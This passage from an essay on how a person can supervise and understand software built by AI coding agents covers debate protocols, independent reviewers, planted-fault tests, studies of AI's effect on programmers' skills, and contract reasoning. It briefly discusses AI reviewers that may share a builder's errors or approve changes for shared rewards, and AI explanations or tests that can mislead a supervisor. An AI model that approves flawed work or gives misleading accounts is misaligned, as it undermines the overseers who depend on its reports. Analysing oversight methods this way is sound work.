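Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One model breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, so it can express doubt without locating the flaw. Their mathematical guarantee covers only arguments whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates.

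With software, the critic can sometimes show that the conclusion is false by running the software. If the critic can make a test copy charge a customer twice, nobody has to find the mistake among the 300 cases.

### What makes a reviewer independent?

Safety engineers often have people outside the development team verify critical software. IEEE 1012, a standard for this work, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. This means the checkers should form their own view of the problem, choose their own methods, and not depend on the developers for their budget. A supervisor can seek similar independence in a second model by separating its information, methods and incentives from the builder's.

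Giving the reviewer separate information matters most for catching misread requirements. A reviewer that gets the builder's specification, code and account starts with the builder's reading of the £50 rule. One that gets the owner's old receipts may find the error even if it and the builder are copies of the same model. Knight and Leveson noted that an earlier experiment had used specifications in three languages, all written by the same person, so only the notation was independent.

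If the builder argues from the code, a reviewer with a separate method might run the service. The builder and reviewer can also share incentives. If a company rewards both for the number of changes merged, the easiest way for either to score well is for the reviewer to approve the change. Sumner's reviewing agents were instead instructed to reject workarounds that needed a paragraph to justify them.

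Even with all three separations, the reviewers may not be independent. A supervisor can test this by planting flaws and estimating the correlation between the reviewers' misses. Suppose she plants 40 and each reviewer misses 8, including 5 that both miss. The overlap is 5 ÷ 40 = 12.5%, and the formula gives ρ = (0.125 − 0.04) ÷ 0.16, or about 0.53. With only 40 flaws this is a rough estimate, and it covers only the kinds of flaw she thought to plant.

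Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that even far larger experiments can't justify assuming independent failures in life-critical software, where the required failure rate is extremely low. A shop can tolerate more uncertainty, but it should also be wary of multiplying two small miss rates.

### An opinion or a failing test

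The correlation between the reviewer's errors and the builder's matters most when the reviewer approves. If the reviewer reports no problems, the supervisor still has to consider how often it misses errors and which errors it shares with the builder. A written objection is more useful, but someone still has to investigate it. People checking DocPrism's flags needed 5 to 15 minutes per function.

A failing test can settle the matter faster. Suppose the reviewer returns a script that runs the £45 crash test and reports two charges instead of one. The supervisor can have an engineer run it on a test copy that the reviewer can't alter. If the engineer also counts two charges, it doesn't matter whether the reviewer is a copy of the builder or even whether it understood the design.

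She still has to agree with the expected result, because models sometimes write tests that reject correct code. It is easy to agree that one payment should produce one charge. But if a test script requires free delivery for a £60 basket with a £15 voucher, she should ask the owner before accepting it.

If the reviewing model tries to write a failing test and can't, that is better evidence for the design than an approval based on reading alone, especially if the same model usually finds planted crashes and race conditions. The person running the review can keep the test scripts that passed, with a list of what each one tried, so that the next reviewer can try something else.

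## What must a person do to understand a part, and does that cover the whole?

A supervisor can have good reason to rely on the payment service without understanding it. If engineers have crashed it many times in many places, and the card company's log always shows one charge, that record is evidence even if no one can explain it. Similarly, doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain. Conversely, the supervisor who traced the crash between steps 3 and 4 of the original service understood those steps well enough to know that nobody should rely on them.

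She still needs understanding for work that a passing test suite can't do. Someone has to judge whether the tests check the right thing, which the agents' own delivery tests did not. Someone also has to work out what the service will do if the card company introduces a kind of reply that no test covers, and which parts of it a new feature for the shop would affect. An agent can do much of this, but then she is relying on its account again.

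### Can a person understand a design by being told about it?

The philosopher Alison Hills argued in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that being told something can give a person knowledge without understanding. In her example, someone accepts that eating meat is wrong because a trustworthy friend says so. This person may know that it is wrong, but she can't say why, and she has no idea what to think about eating eggs. Hills extended the view beyond morality in *Understanding Why* (2016). She argued that to understand why something is true, a person must be able to follow an explanation of it, give one in her own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same for similar cases that nobody has explained to her. A friend can't give someone these abilities just by telling her that something is true.

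Others think understanding is nothing more than knowledge. Sliwa defends this view, called reductionism, in *Understanding and Knowing*. If it is right, and people can gain knowledge by being told, they can presumably gain understanding that way too. Everyday cases seem to support this. If an electrician says the fuse blew because the kettle and the heater share a circuit, most people understand at once, and can work out that moving the heater to another circuit will help.

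Hills can reply that the listener already knew a lot about fuses and supplied the abilities herself. A child who heard the same sentence could repeat it but not use it. Both sides can therefore accept that what a listener gains from an explanation depends on what she already knows and can do. A supervisor doesn't have to settle the dispute to find out what she has gained from an agent's explanation. She can try to use it on a case the agent didn't mention.

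She also has to compare her answer with the actual system. If the explanation is false, she may acquire every ability on Hills's list but apply them to a design that the system doesn't have. For example, a person who wrongly believes that the payment service stores the key before charging can reason fluently about crashes and reach the wrong conclusion each time.

### What documents leave out

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' own knowledge, with the code and documents as by-products. He called this knowledge a theory, borrowing the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do a thing, and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Naur thought that programmers with the theory of a program could do three things that its documents could not fully convey:

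- explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world;
- justify why each part is the way it is;
- see how a new demand resembles what the program already does, and so where a change belongs.

One of his two cases concerned a compiler that group A had written and group B had to extend to a slightly larger language. Group B had the annotated code, full documentation and long written discussions of the design. Even so, in several major instances it proposed patches that would have wrecked the compiler's structure. The existing structure already had the facilities group B needed, and the documentation discussed them at length. Members of group A saw the problem instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had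 made it useless.

The other case was a factory-monitoring system of about 200,000 lines of code. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it since the design stage, and relied almost entirely on their knowledge of the system and the annotated code. The customers' programmers had the documentation and full guidance, but kept running into difficulties that the first group resolved easily.

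Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. A dead program can keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes apparent only when someone asks for a change that can't be made intelligently. He considered it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documents alone.

Two cases that he had seen or heard about can't support a claim that strong. They show that good documents were not enough for these programmers. Group B might have done better with more time. But the compiler case suggests a way to use a builder's knowledge. Group A's comments on group B's proposals got the design across after its written explanations had failed to. A supervisor may similarly learn more by proposing a design change and asking the agents what is wrong with it than by asking them to describe the design.

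The comparison with group A is limited because an agent in a new session has only the repository and its notes, which puts it closer to group B. Naur believed that only people could hold a theory of a program, so by his definition a system that agents built and no person understands is dead on the day it is finished, however well it runs. He may turn out to be wrong about language models, but a supervisor who can't tell whether an agent has the theory is in much the same position as one whose agent lacks it.

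### Four tests of a person's grasp

Hills's list and Naur's cases suggest four tasks for a person who thinks she understands a part of a system. She should do them without the model's help and write down each answer before anyone checks it. The example here is the repaired payment service, which marks a key "pending", sends it to the card company, and then marks it "finished". The card company charges once for each key.

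The easiest task is to predict an output. Suppose the service crashes just after the card company has charged £45. The shop retries with the same key, the payment goes through, and the shop then sends the request a third time by mistake. The person must say how many requests reach the card company and how many charges it makes. Two requests reach it, because the key is still marked "pending" when the shop retries, so the service contacts the card company again. The card company makes only one charge because it recognises the key. By the third request the key is marked "finished", so the service stops there. Someone who has only memorised "one charge per payment" will get the number of charges right but have to guess the number of requests. An engineer can check both numbers in the log of the stand-in for the card company.

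She should also be able to say what breaks if a line changes. If the service no longer sends the key to the card company, ordinary payments still work, but a retry after a crash can charge the customer twice. If the service sends the key but never writes the "pending" mark, customers still pay only once because of the card company's rule, and the shop loses only its record of payments that crashed and that nobody retried.

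Finding a planted fault is closer to what happens when a system fails. An engineer edits a copy of the service so that it treats any stored key as proof of payment, even one marked "pending". He tells the supervisor only that a customer received goods for free after a crash. She should be able to point to step 2 and explain that the crash came before the charge, and that the retry found the key and stopped. The engineer confirms this by restoring the original line, repeating the crash and seeing one charge.

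The last task is to make a small change safely. Suppose the shop wants to let customers try another card when the bank refuses the first. If the second attempt uses the old key, the service will find that key marked "finished" and repeat the refusal, so the attempt needs a new key. But a new key is safe only after a definite refusal. If the first reply was lost, the card company may already have charged the first card, and a new key would let it charge the second too. The supervisor should have tests ready for both situations before she changes anything, and the old tests should still pass afterwards.

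She can't pass these tests by repeating what the agents told her, though she could pass some by luck. A guesser has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five yes-or-no questions right, so questions that ask for numbers, line locations and reasons are better. As with software tests, the agents can help write the questions but shouldn't supply the answers.

### Willison's word cloud

In *Interactive explanations*, Willison writes that he had always wanted to know how word clouds work, so he had Claude write a Rust program that makes them. In its report, Claude described the layout as "Archimedean spiral placement with per-word random angular offset". An Archimedean spiral is one whose turns are evenly spaced. The phrase names the method, but Willison found it did not help him much.

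Willison then asked for a walkthrough of the code, which taught him how the program was organised. He still had no intuitive grasp of how it placed the words, so he asked for an animation. It showed a box for each word. If the box overlapped a word already on the page, the program moved it outwards along the spiral until it found a free spot. He writes that watching this gave him the intuitive understanding he had lacked.

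He probably did understand it, but feeling that he understood it doesn't establish that he did. Palod's participants felt that an argument had helped them about as often when the answer was wrong as when it was right. Also, Willison had Claude make the animation from the written walkthrough, so the animation could match the walkthrough and still differ from the Rust program.

He could check by applying the four tasks to the Rust program:

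1. Give it two words of the same size and predict where they go. The first should land in the middle and the second just clear of it.
2. Say what happens without the overlap check. Every word should land in the middle.
3. Have someone alter the check so that it compares each word only with the previous one, and find the fault from the picture, in which words overlap older ones.
4. Leave a small gap around each word. Enlarging the box in the overlap check should be enough.

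If the program behaved as he expected, he would have verified that he understood how it places words, but he might still have no idea how it chooses their sizes.

### How much people understand of code that an AI wrote

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) describes an experiment that compared how well 35 students, academics and professional developers understood different pieces of code. Each participant wrote one short piece of Java by hand, produced another with a chat model's help, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted four or five faults in each piece, such as a plus sign in place of a minus, and asked participants to find them without running the code.

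| Code | Faults found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's own | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Produced with the chat model | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Unseen | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

People understood the model's code less well than their own, but much better than a stranger's. Producing it took them about 14½ minutes, compared with 24½ for their own. On these small tasks, they later lost far less time than they had saved, but they also missed more faults. Many, including one who described his approach as "tests pass, zap, done", had hardly checked the model's code.

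The results also show two weaknesses of planted-fault tests. First, participants said they found 59% of the faults in their own code, and 34% of those in the model's code, by remembering the original. A person can notice that a sign has changed without knowing why it was there, which is a reason to give her the symptom and ask her to explain it. Second, strangers who had only a description still found two-thirds of the faults. A supervisor who does as well on a short piece of code has shown that she can read carefully, but not that the agents' explanation taught her anything.

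Participants' own ratings were somewhat informative, since each extra point on a five-point scale was associated with about 20% less time per fault. But the participants had just worked on the code themselves, and a supervisor who has only read an explanation is more prone to the illusion of explanatory depth.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied learning rather than knowledge of one's own code. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once, which none of them had used before. A random half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026). Shen and Tamkin report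 a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or 15%, which doesn't quite match those averages. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a supervisor most needs. People without the assistant had run into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, which may be how they learned. Among people with the assistant, scores varied widely with how they used it:

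| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
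| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The groups are very small, and people chose how to work, so those who asked good questions may have been more interested or more able. Anthropic therefore does not claim that the pattern of use caused the scores. The table is still worth a supervisor's attention because the people at the top also let the model write the code, and differed from those in the fourth row mainly in what they did afterwards.

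Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, points out that about half of the group with AI spent most of their time retyping the model's code, and that they scored as badly as those who pasted it. Retyping code evidently isn't enough to understand it. He also argues that people who work faster get more chances to learn. If a programmer with AI learns 75% as much from each task, he breaks even by doing a third more tasks. That may be true of general knowledge, but it is less reassuring for a supervisor, who can't fix the payment service by knowing a little about many other parts.

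Coding agents leave people with even less to do than chat assistants do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, and the rest used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Agent users produced more accurate games in less time, but did worse when asked what was in their code and what it was for. Novices with the agent submitted games as accurate as the experts' but understood them less.

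The agent users did not do clearly worse on one type of question, which asked how the game would change if a given piece of code changed. These questions showed the code, so students could reason from it without having written or memorised it. This is encouraging for a supervisor, who can also look at the code whenever she likes. When the students had to add features without the agent, those who had used it earlier did slightly better, because they started from more complete games. After the researchers adjusted for this head start, those who had not used it did better.

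Other evidence on learning is mixed. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh (2026) found that students with ChatGPT scored higher than students without it on programming tasks (89% vs. 69%) but lower on recall straight afterwards (41% vs. 53%). But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a 2026 survey, cites a study of 211 people in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain lasted at least a week. It was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations of concepts, though again they had chosen to do so.

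An agent's explanation can therefore help someone learn how a design works even if it is weak evidence that the design is sound. The person has to do something with the explanation afterwards, such as the four tasks, and most of the people who only collected working code didn't do this.

### Cognitive debt

Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, is one of several writers who call the accumulated loss of understanding "cognitive debt". The older term "technical debt" means shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder. Cognitive debt is in people's heads, so a team can have a lot of it even when its code is clean.

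Storey illustrates the idea with a team of students on a course she taught. They built a product quickly, but by the seventh or eighth week they could not make simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code. When she questioned them, nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. This is an anecdote about one team, and the code may really have been messy, so it can't show whether the code or the lack of understanding made changes so difficult.

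*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) collects 76 accounts by practitioners, mostly from blog posts and similar sources. Many describe losing understanding without noticing while the code worked and the tests passed. The accounts show that the worry is widespread among people who write about it, but not how often the problem occurs, because the researchers searched for accounts of lost understanding and many of the writers were responding to an earlier post by Storey, a co-author of the review.

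One developer quoted in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) says that when a bug appears in code nobody understands, his team has an AI find and fix it, then reruns the old tests. This can work for a long time, but it fails when the old tests don't cover the fault. For example, a payment service may have a fault that appears only if the service crashes at a particular moment, which no test has made it do.

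The word "debt" can also mislead, because some gaps in understanding never need to be filled. Tavantzis and colleagues count a gap as debt only if people need the missing understanding for present or future work, and they note that one person's ignorance does little harm if a colleague can fill in. Willison doesn't mind having only a rough idea of code that fetches data from a database and outputs it. A supervisor with hundreds of parts to look after therefore doesn't need to understand them all, provided that she chooses the right ones to leave out.

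### When every part keeps its contract

Suppose that, between them, several people have come to understand every part of a system. They might still not know whether the whole works.

Engineers connect the parts with contracts. A contract states what a part guarantees and what it assumes in return. A kettle, for example, guarantees boiling water on the assumption that the socket supplies 230 volts. Anyone who has checked the kettle and the socket can conclude that the kettle will boil in this kitchen, without knowing anything about power stations. This is assume-guarantee reasoning, and in general it runs as follows:

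1. If A is true, part P guarantees G.
2. Part Q guarantees A.
3. So P and Q together guarantee G.

Contracts between parts make large systems manageable, because a person who works on part P needs to know only the contract of part Q, which P uses, and not Q's code. That person can conclude that P will work with Q only if Q guarantees what P assumes.

Now suppose the agents put a queue between the shop and the payment service. The queue delivers each payment request, and delivers it again if no reply comes. The agents have the queue put a new key on each delivery to tell them apart in the logs.

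| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Payment service | A retry has the same key as the original request, and the card company charges once per key | One charge per key |
| Queue | Nothing about keys | It delivers each request at least once, with a new key each time |
| Card company | Nothing about orders | One charge per key |

A customer then places an order for £45:

1. The queue delivers the request with key K1.
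2. The service has the card company charge £45, but the reply gets lost.
3. The queue delivers the request again, with key K2.
4. The service doesn't find K2 in its database, so it asks for a charge.
5. The card company has never seen K2 either, and charges another £45.

Every part met its contract, but the customer paid twice, once for K1 and once for K2. The supervisor wanted one charge per order, and one charge per key guarantees that only if each order has a single key. One person could pass all four tests on the payment service, and a colleague could pass them on the queue, without either noticing the fault.

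They could find it by writing each assumption next to the guarantee that is meant to satisfy it. No guarantee satisfies the assumption "A retry has the same key", and the queue's guarantee contradicts it. This check takes minutes and doesn't require knowing what happens inside either part. They could fix the problem by having the shop create the key and the queue pass it on unchanged. The shop would create a new key only when a customer tries another card after a definite refusal.

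The method works only for assumptions that somebody has written down. If the agents that built the payment service took it for granted that keys don't change, the table would have looked complete. So an engineer should also repeat the crash test with the queue in place. The stand-in's log would show two charges under two keys.

Parts can also interfere without exchanging any messages. Suppose the database accepts 100 connections, and the contracts for two parts limit each to 60. On a busy day, both parts stay within their limits but together try to open 120. Neither contract mentions the other part, because whoever wrote it had no reason to.

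A chain of contracts can also be circular. Suppose the queue guarantees to send a request if the service has signalled that it is ready, and the service guarantees to signal if it has received a request. If each waits for the other, nothing happens, yet both contracts still hold. Circular reasoning can be valid for guarantees that a part will never do something harmful, since one part would have to violate its guarantee first. For a guarantee that something will eventually happen, somebody has to check that one of the parts can start without waiting for the other.

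### What thirty faultless parts show

No supervisor can examine everything, so she might pick 30 parts at random, study each one closely and find no faults. If a share p of all the parts is faulty, and the system is large, the chance of a clean sample is:

(1 − p)³⁰

This falls to 5% when p is about 9.5%:

(1 − 0.095)³⁰ ≈ 0.05

So she can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one part in ten is faulty. In a system of 2,000 parts, nearly 190 could still be faulty. The confidence level means that if the true rate were 9.5% or higher, at most one such sample in twenty would contain no faulty parts. To lower the limit to 1%, she would need to check 299 parts and find no faults.

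The calculation also assumes that she never overlooks a fault in a part she examines. Oertel's participants found 67% of the planted faults in unfamiliar code. If she had the same chance of noticing a faulty part, the limit would rise to 0.095 ÷ 0.67, or about 14%. The parts must also be chosen at random, so the formula doesn't apply if the agents suggest which ones to look at or she picks the ones that seem easy.

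Finding no faults in 30 separate parts reveals nothing about faults between parts. The queue and the payment service would each have passed, so the sample was just as likely to come back clean with the double charge as without it. A system of 400 parts has 79,800 possible pairs, and a sample of 30 parts contains 435 of them. Most pairs never interact, so she would do better to have a script list the connections that exist and pick 30 of those at random. If she found no faults in those 30, the same limit of about 10% would apply to the share of connections that are faulty. She would still miss faults that need three parts at once, such as one that occurs only with a lost reply, a queue and a card company that deletes old keys.

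### Which parts to understand first

A random sample is useful for estimating how many faults there are, but it is a poor way to find the ones that matter. For that, a supervisor can make a rough estimate of what each part could cost her:

expected loss = chance of a fault × cost of the fault × share of such faults that other checks would miss

With invented figures for the shop:

| Part | Chance of a fault | Cost | Missed by other checks | Expected loss |
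|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment retries | 5% | £20,000 | 50% | £500 |
| Delivery charge | 10% | £5,000 | 10% | £50 |
| Sales chart | 20% | £100 | 100% | £20 |

The chart is the least worth understanding, even though it is the most likely to be wrong. The delivery charge ranks low because replaying old orders would expose most mistakes in it. But she should also consider how long each part takes to understand. If the delivery charge takes half an hour and the retries take ten hours, she could save £100 per hour spent on delivery and £50 per hour spent on retries, so she should begin with delivery. She will have to guess the figures, but even with guesses she would avoid starting with whichever part the agents explain best.

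The formula counts only faults that exist now, so it leaves out some of the value of understanding a part. A part that the shop expects to change every month, or that many others depend on, deserves more attention than its expected loss alone would justify.

It probably makes sense for her to follow one order through the whole system, from the customer's click to the card company's log, before she studies any part in depth, and to note what each part assumes about the one before it. She will then see the connections where faults like the queue's new keys arise, and find out which contracts nobody has written down.

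Storey suggests that at least one person should fully understand each AI-generated change before it ships. That may suit a small team with slow-moving code. It would hardly be possible at a company where agents write most of the code, and applying it to every sales chart would take time needed for the payment code. A team can instead divide the important parts among its members, as long as somebody is responsible for the connections between them.

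She understands only the version of the part that she studied. If the agents rewrite the retry logic next week, she may confidently give answers that were right for the old code but are now wrong. She can keep her questions with the part they concern and answer them again whenever the agents change it. If the log no longer matches her predictions, either the agents have broken something or her understanding is out of date.
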